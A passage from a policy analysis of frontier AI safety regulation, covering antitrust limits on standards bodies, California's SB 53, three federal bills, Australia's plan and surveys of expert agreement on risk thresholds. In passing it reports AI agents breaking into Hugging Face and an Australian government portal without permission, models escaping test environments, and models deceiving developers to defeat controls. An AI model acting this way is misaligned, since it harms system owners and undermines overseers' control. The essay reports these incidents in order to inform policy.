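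The requirement has a safety reason, since nobody can recall a published model. For the same reason, it is awkward to leave open developers out of the first round, because the authority would have least influence over the models that are hardest to correct after release. Inviting those developers to help write the rules would answer part of the objection but would probably slow the work.

### The antitrust problem

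A standards body consists largely of competitors who make agreements with each other, and American antitrust law forbids such agreements if they unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

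Some kinds of cooperation carry more antitrust risk than others. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against the harm to competition, and a common form for reporting incidents would probably pass that test. An agreement not to build a better model before a certain date looks more like an agreement to restrict output, which courts treat much more harshly. OpenAI's shared limits and Amodei's shared slowdown therefore carry more risk than most of the tasks planned for the new authority. A company that pauses on its own, as OpenAI did in September, runs little antitrust risk.

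Even an ordinary standard can lead to liability if a company misuses the process. In 1971 an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device was also vice-chairman of a subcommittee for ASME's boiler code. He helped draft a question to ASME about the design of a competitor, Hydrolevel, and the subcommittee's chairman sent a reply suggesting that the design was unsafe. The executive's company then used the reply to turn customers against Hydrolevel. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme.

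FINRA is partly protected from such suits because the SEC supervises it, and courts have held that antitrust law gives way where it would conflict with that supervision. The new authority could not use this defence, but a 2004 law offers a weaker one. It limits damages against a standards organisation that notifies the government and follows open and balanced procedures, but it does not protect the companies that take part. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies, though they welcomed guidance from regulators on what the companies may discuss.

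## The view that governments should act before consensus forms

Supporters of immediate government action accept that the tests are weak and the experts divided, but they fear that serious harm will come before the experts agree. They also think a good law can bring agreement closer. A legislature can bind a company that would rather not join a standards body, and voters can replace legislators if they dislike the result.

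On 16 September 2026 a group of American advocacy organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking them to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, and include Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the letter (ARI, 2026).

### Acceptable risk as a public choice

Experts could agree on how dangerous a model is without settling whether to release it, because how much risk is tolerable depends on a society's values. A patient who hopes the model will speed up a cure might accept the risk, while someone with nothing to gain might not. The developer's engineers know more about the model than either of them, but this gives the engineers no special right to choose for them.

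Democracies usually rely on legislatures, and the agencies that answer to them, to turn society's values into safety limits, as they do for medicines and nuclear plants. This is a strong argument for letting governments choose the limits, but a weaker one for having them design the tests, which takes technical knowledge they often lack. A government also has reasons to be lenient if it buys models for its army or fears falling behind a rival country.

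*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. The proposal bases its scale on the biosafety levels of American laboratories and the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear sites, and would give agencies six months to publish it. That looks ambitious, because the nuclear categories depend mainly on how much radioactive material a site holds, and nobody has found a comparable quantity to measure in an AI model.

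### Who gains from disagreement

If governments wait for consensus, anyone who profits from delay has a reason to keep disagreeing. Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $200 million in lost sales and reduce the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. Waiting would save the public $500 million on average. But if the company could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected saving would be only $50 million, so it would lose money by waiting. Such a company has a motive to question any test that might hold up its product, and while the science is this young it will always find something to question, though it may do so sincerely.

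The evidence that developers behave this way is weaker than the argument. The most discussed case is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would also override some state laws.

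Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic answered that it had openly advocated the same proposals since June. A company that lobbies for a narrow law is not necessarily trying to prevent agreement, and Anthropic is also planning a standards body with Google and OpenAI. The episode is better evidence that a developer may want a different limit from the one the public wants.

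### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the problem facing lawmakers the "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early response may entrench policies that don't work, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious risks. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the report adds that a law can itself generate the evidence for the next decision.

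One example is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Because companies have much of the expertise, the law leaves it to them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their practices work. The idea first appeared in a report on frontier AI commissioned by California's governor.

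SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The state receives documents and reports from companies, but the law does not provide for inspections or require outside testing. The Carnegie report accepts that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and calls the law a first step. The governor signed two bills in 2026 that add to the law. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors.

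The report's writers know the law unusually well but are not detached from it. Scott Singer of Carnegie led the writing, and Marta Ziosi again contributed. One contributor has since joined the state office that receives companies' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, covers developers whose models exceed a compute threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

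A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects. They include its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. The framework must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

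For each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

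SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The law sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood, so each company can interpret "foreseeable and material" differently. Two developers could therefore publish quite different limits and both comply, much as they can under the EU's Code of Practice.

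The definition would also probably exclude a gang that used a model to attack small companies with ransomware, because no single attack would do $1 billion of damage. The clause on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. Loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt and no catastrophe follows, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to defeat its controls, the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. Air safety investigators learn a lot from near misses, but this definition will exclude many near misses involving AI, which is a serious weakness in a law whose main purpose is to gather evidence.

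### The clause about standards

The first of the ten subjects is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law names no standard and does not require the developer to adopt one. A company could cover this subject by writing that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follows the Frontier Model Forum's reports on testing, or by explaining that it found nothing suitable for its newest models and uses its own methods.

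Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the Forum's reports set a common limit on risk, so for now the clause mainly requires developers to explain their approach.

The clause could become more important without being amended. If a committee agrees on how to run and report a test of hacking ability, every large developer will have to describe how it approaches that standard. Developers must also comply with their own frameworks, so if one writes a voluntary standard into its framework, the Attorney General can hold it to that standard.

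This also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise a company to promise as little as possible. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could do essentially nothing about these risks and say that it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy, though it would have to justify the change publicly, which may embarrass some companies more than others. ARI preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court can apply a word like "reasonable" before anyone has agreed on a numerical threshold, though companies learn what it means only as cases come up.

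### Three federal bills

Three bills before Congress at the end of 2026 go further than SB 53. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. It required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, Targeted News Service reports.

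*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Each bill would also let states keep stronger laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The government, in binding safety standards | The government, which must approve a model before release | Nobody; there are no binding federal safety standards |
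| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Whether the government can block a release | Yes, by decision of the Commerce Secretary | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, if the model is dangerous |

MONITOR would require approval before a company releases a model. SAFE would require a test before a company uses a new model internally too, which matters for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. SAFE would also let the regulator require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as letting the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

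SAFE's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other duties would begin only after 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, those duties would have started in June 2028. An ISO standard also usually takes at least 18 months, so a law meant to avoid waiting for the standards bodies could end up no faster than they are.

The choice of tester depends partly on how many labs need testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing another federal blueprint, notes that there are only about five frontier labs. Government testers could therefore be quicker and more independent than a private assessment industry, which would first have to be built. However, they would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release, and an approval requirement would be weak if the agency behind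 it were weak.

None of the three bills was law in early December. SAFE was the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, who wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" before wide release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Letting states go further may also cost votes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that included both a power to block models and a clause overriding state AI laws.

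### Australia's plan

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without permission. The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would impose six duties on developers of the most sophisticated models (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*).

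Developers would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- submit their models to independent evaluation
- tell the government quickly about significant incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- update their practices as standards evolve

A new regulator would enforce the duties. The government planned to legislate in early 2027, but when it made the announcement it had no bill, no settled threshold for which companies the law would cover and no schedule of penalties.

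Australia had relied on voluntary guidance until then, so a single incident seems to have changed its policy more than any new agreement among experts did. The government expects to cope without such agreement by using the last duty on the list, under which it can require companies to keep up with standards that do not exist yet and the regulator can decide how much they must do. A developer reading the list in November 2026 would know roughly what kind of work to prepare for, but not whether a particular model would pass.

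### Rules that harden around a weak test

Lock-in is a particular danger once a test is written into a statute. If the test was poor to begin with, or becomes outdated as models change, the law may protect developers more than the public, because a developer that has passed can tell a court that it did what the law required.

The usual reply, which the Tony Blair Institute paper also gives, is that the legislature should set the duty in law and leave the detail to a body that can update it. California's approach is weaker. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the law's definitions in light of new technology and "widely accepted" standards, but only the legislature can make the changes.

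Another reply is to give the rules an expiry date, so that someone has to justify them again. This can go wrong if the whole law expires, as when Congress let the American programme for securing chemical plants against terrorists lapse in July 2023. Inspectors lost their authority although the plants were as dangerous as before. It would be safer to let only the test named in the law expire and keep the duty to test. A developer whose test had lapsed would then have to justify another one, and that inconvenience would give it a reason to help find a replacement.

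### Officials with too much discretion

Without agreed criteria, whoever has the power to block models must rely on their own judgement. An official could hold up a company that had criticised the government, or approve a dangerous model because the army wanted it. This worry has some basis in recent events. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the government's overall approach a licensing system in practice. Staff at the federal centre that tests AI models were also reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

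Defenders of legislation can use the same facts. The government already has this discretion, and a statute could limit it by requiring written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal. Jacobs and her cosponsors promise "due process" in the SAFE AI Act.

Precise triggers would help more, but they can delay government action. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that proposals for emergency shutdowns assume someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe, without settling what evidence is enough. Anthropic's draft bill is much more definite. But suppose a model could help a skilled group make a dangerous virus over the next eight months. The risk would be grave, but a court might not call it imminent, and the government would then have to wait. A vaguer rule would let the government act sooner, but also for bad reasons. How much vagueness to accept depends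 partly on how much people trust the officials who would use the power.

### Smaller developers

SB 53 uses a revenue threshold to limit the cost to small companies. Developers that exceed the compute threshold but earn less than $500 million must still publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents. They do not have to publish a safety framework or summaries of their risk assessments. Lawfare notes that the basic duties apply even before a company has any revenue.

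This answers the objection about cost fairly well but weakens safety somewhat. A new company with billions of dollars of investment and no sales could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid the heavier duties. The legislature acknowledged in the law part of this problem, that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that it may then need to legislate again. A threshold based on development spending would cover a new company like this sooner.

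### Disclosure before limits

A government that doesn't know where to set a limit can first require companies to disclose what they do, then use that evidence to set one. Defenders of the EU's Code hope for the same. Regulators seem readiest to agree on disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, which usually opposes regulation, praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than rigid technical requirements while the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour.

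On 18 November 2026, less than 14 months after SB 53 became law, California published recommendations for further regulation. Under them, the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also lists powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

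The announcement attributes California's change of mind to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws in outside systems, not to anything companies had filed under SB 53. The change is therefore good evidence that a government can legislate twice in quick succession, but it does little to show that disclosures informed the content of the second law. A baseline drawn up in response to escapes may also do little to address slower or less visible harms.

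The second law had not yet passed. Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (Focal News, 2026) reported plans for an executive order to prepare state agencies to enforce the new rules. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026). If the bills pass, the state will have to write its baseline standards while experts still disagree about what belongs in them.

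## How far experts and developers agree on risks and safeguards

California's officials will have some existing agreement to build on. Most experts and developers would name biological weapons and cyberattacks among the dangers of frontier models, and most think a developer should test for these dangers before release. Far fewer could say which test result should stop the release. The procedures that nearly everyone accepts are an argument for standardising risk management now, but the lack of agreed limits supports those who call detailed standards premature.

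### Which risks matter

Developers' own safety policies largely agree on two risks but differ on others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware. Six cover the automation of AI research. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia include manipulation, although it is one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must assess. Only Cohere and Nvidia include discrimination.

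These counts probably understate the agreement, because a company may deal with a risk in another document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. Definitions of "catastrophic" also differ. Anthropic uses the word for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold, so Anthropic addresses the state's definition in separate documentation.

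The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, is the broadest attempt to set out what researchers know. The experts agreed that biological misuse had become a practical concern. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such misuse. The experts also favoured using several layers of safeguards, since none is reliable alone. They reported much wider disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI and how many jobs it will displace.

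In February 2026, the report judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. The break-in does not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear way to regain it, but it has probably changed some experts' estimates of the risk.

The report collects evidence and records existing agreement. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that nobody has set up a process for producing agreement, and proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, take on the job. Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence that has built up over time, so shared concern among experts is not enough on its own.

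In surveys, AI researchers have disagreed widely about the gravest risks. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues polled 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a smaller survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because experts have not heard the same arguments, and more discussion could reduce it.

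### Which practices help

Experts agree more readily about practices. For the best-known survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. About 98 per cent agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities, allow outside audits, restrict how people use a model and carry out red teaming.

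Even if all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed with those five practices, about 54 per cent of the people invited would still have supported them. A bigger problem is what the survey measured, because two people can agree that companies should assess risks even if one would stop a release at the first bad sign and the other would almost never stop one.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, surveyed 76 experts on how well 27 measures would reduce particular risks and whether the measures were technically feasible. Three measures stood out, each with the agreement of more than 60 per cent of the experts: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, audits by outsiders before release, and risk assessments before release. That is a solid majority, though well short of 98 per cent, on a harder question that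 is closer to the one a standards committee has to answer.

Both surveys are now dated. Respondents were mostly judging chatbots, and they might rank the measures differently for teams of agents that work for days and can attack other companies. Some of the more recent evidence comes from small workshops, which are better at finding hard questions than at measuring how many experts hold each view.

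The companies' policies show a similar pattern, with broad support for basic commitments and less for more demanding ones. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards for released models, some kind of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven include protection for model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for holding back a release, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Magic and xAI set thresholds without that commitment, so a weak test could lead either company to believe its model was below a threshold it had already crossed.

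METR recorded whether each element was present, so a vague promise counted much the same as a precise one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test, scoring the twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

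Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a framework would get if it matched the highest mark any company earned on each criterion. The ceiling was 54 per cent.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
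| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

A typical company could improve its governance a great deal by copying its rivals. For example, Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Companies can adopt this practice from older industries without waiting for AI research. Copying would help much less with analysing and evaluating risks, because even the best existing practices combined score only 39 per cent.

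The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. The criteria come from a proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the paper's authors, and a different group might have chosen others. Low scores also don't show that the companies disagree, since all twelve could omit the same thing. Scores also become outdated as policies change. Anthropic's 34 per cent describes a framework that it replaced in February 2026, and it had revised the new one four times by July.

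### Three kinds of open problem

A company may score badly because nobody knows what to do, because the usual methods don't suit AI, or because it has not done what everyone recommends. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues sorted the problems by these three explanations. For each step of risk management, they reviewed the literature and compared what existing standards require with what developers do. They then listed the remaining questions and named the people best placed to work on each.

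They did not propose solutions, and they left out communication, monitoring and record-keeping. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the number of problems listed at each step, since a list may be short only because few people have studied that step.

Their first type of problem is a lack of scientific or technical consensus. One example is how to build a risk model, which traces how a danger leads to harm and estimates how often that happens. Nuclear engineers do this by working backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and forwards from a fault to its possible results. They know the parts of a reactor and have decades of data on how they fail.

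Suppose three safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attempts to use a language model for ransomware: the model's training to refuse, a monitor on the account and the victim's spam filter. If they fail independently, 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But if every disguise that gets a request past the model also gets it past the monitor, 1 in 100 does. There is little data to show which assumption is closer to the truth, so competent analysts could defend either.

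*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who did not agree on a method. It compared two leading proposals. One breaks an attack into steps and estimates each step. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, with probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. The paper found no consensus on what counts as the "state of the art" in risk modeling, although the EU's Code requires developers to use it. The AI Office may therefore have to enforce this requirement before experts agree on what it means.

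Another problem of the first type is how to trace harm back to a model. Developers can hide a pattern in a model's output so that investigators can later identify which model produced it. This would help them trace a wave of phishing emails, but a pattern that identified individual accounts could also expose a journalist's source. Experts have yet to agree on how to balance accountability against privacy.

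The second type is a conflict with established risk management, which often lets a company add up its risks and accept a small increase in one in exchange for a larger reduction in another. This works in a factory where both risks are injuries to the same workers. It is much harder to say how many ransomware attacks a model would have to prevent to make up for a slightly higher chance of an epidemic, or for more discrimination in hiring. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately. It remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should always make the whole model unacceptable.

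Organisations can also disagree about who counts as a model's producer and who as its user. An organisation following a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 has to work out its role, for example as a developer or a customer. A hospital that buys a model and trains it further on its own records is arguably both. The hospital and the original developer may then each assume that the other is managing the risk of the altered model giving dangerous advice.

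The third type is poor implementation despite consensus. For example, the EU's Code requires safety margins and they are routine in engineering, but many frameworks have none. Developers also apply thresholds in different ways. Crossing one of Meta's can halt development, while Anthropic and OpenAI have used theirs more to add stronger safeguards at each level. Outsiders find it hard to compare the two approaches, whereas in American aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone.

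Some of these labels are debatable. Ziosi and colleagues list ten problems under planning, the step that includes deciding how much risk to accept. They label five as conflicts with established methods, five as poor implementation, and none as a lack of consensus, probably because that type covers only scientific and technical disputes. None of the three types covers disagreements about values, so the classification can't show how much of the argument over acceptable risk comes from value disagreements.

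### How much risk is acceptable

Many older industries judge acceptable risk by a principle known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable", even where they lack a single numerical limit. Under this principle, some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, some are low enough to accept, and a company has to keep reducing those in between until further reductions are no longer reasonable. A capability threshold doesn't fit this scheme well, because it marks the point at which a kind of harm becomes possible without measuring how likely the harm is. Thresholds work even less well for harms such as discrimination, which do not depend on a model becoming more capable.

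Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. Their baselines include what people could do without AI, the company's previous model and the models its competitors already sell. Using competitors' models as the baseline can let risk rise over time. Suppose there are now 100 attacks a year, and every company may release a model that adds up to 10 per cent to the current level. After ten such releases there could be about 259 attacks a year, although each release met the rule. Ziosi and colleagues note that European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art, but AI developers have no shared baseline.

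Developers agree most on the risk from biological weapons, but even there their thresholds differ. The table gives the levels at which each company would require stronger safeguards or consider stopping. Anthropic's wording is from the July 2026 version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. The other companies' wording is as METR recorded it in December 2025.

| Developer | Help for people with little training | Help for experts or well-funded teams | Baseline |
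|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Replaces scarce specialists, so that a well-funded team could make a novel weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats | An expert could develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model could do the whole job with laboratory equipment | For novices, the tools available in 2021 |
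| Google DeepMind | Enough help for attackers with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill could make known weapons of medium impact | Skilled groups could make high-impact weapons, or novel ones | What only frontier AI would make possible |
| Microsoft | "High" if it helps someone with a science education make a known weapon, "critical" if it does much the same for a low-skilled person | "High" for a novel weapon, "critical" for a highly dangerous one | Not in the threshold itself |
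| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology could develop a weapon | Could help design novel weapons that do much more damage | Not in the threshold itself |

The companies in this table agree substantially. All six worry about a model helping people who could not otherwise make a weapon, and five separately consider help for experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft would treat a model as crossing a threshold if it let science graduates make a known pathogen. A committee could probably draft a shared description of the danger from these texts in a few weeks.

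The committee would find it harder to define "significant" or "meaningful". Suppose 2 of 40 novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure without a model, and 5 of 40 complete it with one. One company could say that the success rate more than doubled. Another could say that the difference was three people and might be chance. A larger trial would settle whether the effect is real, but the companies would still have to decide how large an effect is too large. None of the thresholds in the table gives a figure. This helps explain why Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25 per cent for defining its tolerance for risk.

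The thresholds also keep changing. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised the one for novel weapons to match the danger more closely. The change may well be an improvement, but it would have made a standard that copied the April wording out of date.

Anthropic's willingness to accept risk depends partly on what its rivals do. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of other companies. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do whatever other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the lower biological threshold, it will keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include filters that block dangerous requests and controls on who can bypass them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists these among the commitments that don't depend on competitors. But Anthropic says it cannot promise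 to follow the more ambitious recommendations alone.

The reason it gives is that a careful developer that paused while others carried on could leave the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but every company can make it, which would leave no company's stated limit firm. Anthropic recognises part of this difficulty and thinks third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are good enough. Its position gives some support to the case for government limits, since a binding rule would remove the disadvantage of being careful first.

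### From principles to practice

The record since 2024 gives a rough measure of how far companies follow agreed principles in practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which had capability thresholds. By Stelling and colleagues' scores, none came close to fully defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The promise changed what companies published, but it had the least effect on their definitions of tolerable risk, which would have constrained them most.

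The newest statement of principles is vaguer than the Seoul promise. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI industry leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity, then ran further confidential talks and published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. According to its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as government, universities and civil society.

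The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that one of the ten principles is that "prudence at the frontier" is common sense. Others are that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The principles also require that people always remain in control and mention "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Many companies back the principles, so the inclusion of that phrase suggests that at least some of them do not dismiss the danger.

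But developers can accept the same principle and act differently. Four days before the launch, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A rival that kept releasing models after longer tests could also call itself prudent. Developers can also interpret human control differently. One company might require a person to approve each action an agent takes, while another might only require someone to read a summary at the end of the day.

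Agreement on principles doesn't mean agreement on institutions. Nvidia took part in the Dumfries House work, although its chief executive had publicly opposed the White House's plan for a partnership with the standards body that three developers wanted to create.

The Ditchley Foundation presents the principles as values and limits against which to judge later choices, and says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to treat them as a failed standard. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the companies signatories but finds it unclear whether the principles are legally binding. The Foundation describes the companies only as participants.

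An American agreement will be a better test. In September the White House and leading developers agreed on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and in December they set deadlines for four of its promises. LaCasse reports that developers should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026. Internal controls and independent committees to review compliance are due a month later. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline, but outsiders will be able to check whether each company has an evaluator on time, which they could not do for a quality such as prudence.

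### Who takes part, and what would count as consensus

People who already worry about AI are more likely to join a safety workshop or answer a survey about safety practices. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, which helps explain the 98 per cent. Grace and colleagues approached a much wider group, but only about 15 per cent replied. Companies also select themselves. None of the twelve in METR's comparison is Chinese, so it can't show whether Chinese developers have similar policies.

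The same few people also write many of the documents. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the scored comparison and the paper on risk modelling. Bengio chaired the international report, helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code and sat on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). That committee was broader than most, with members from Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab as well as from North America and Singapore. But all the contributors spoke as individuals, so their agreement does not commit their employers.

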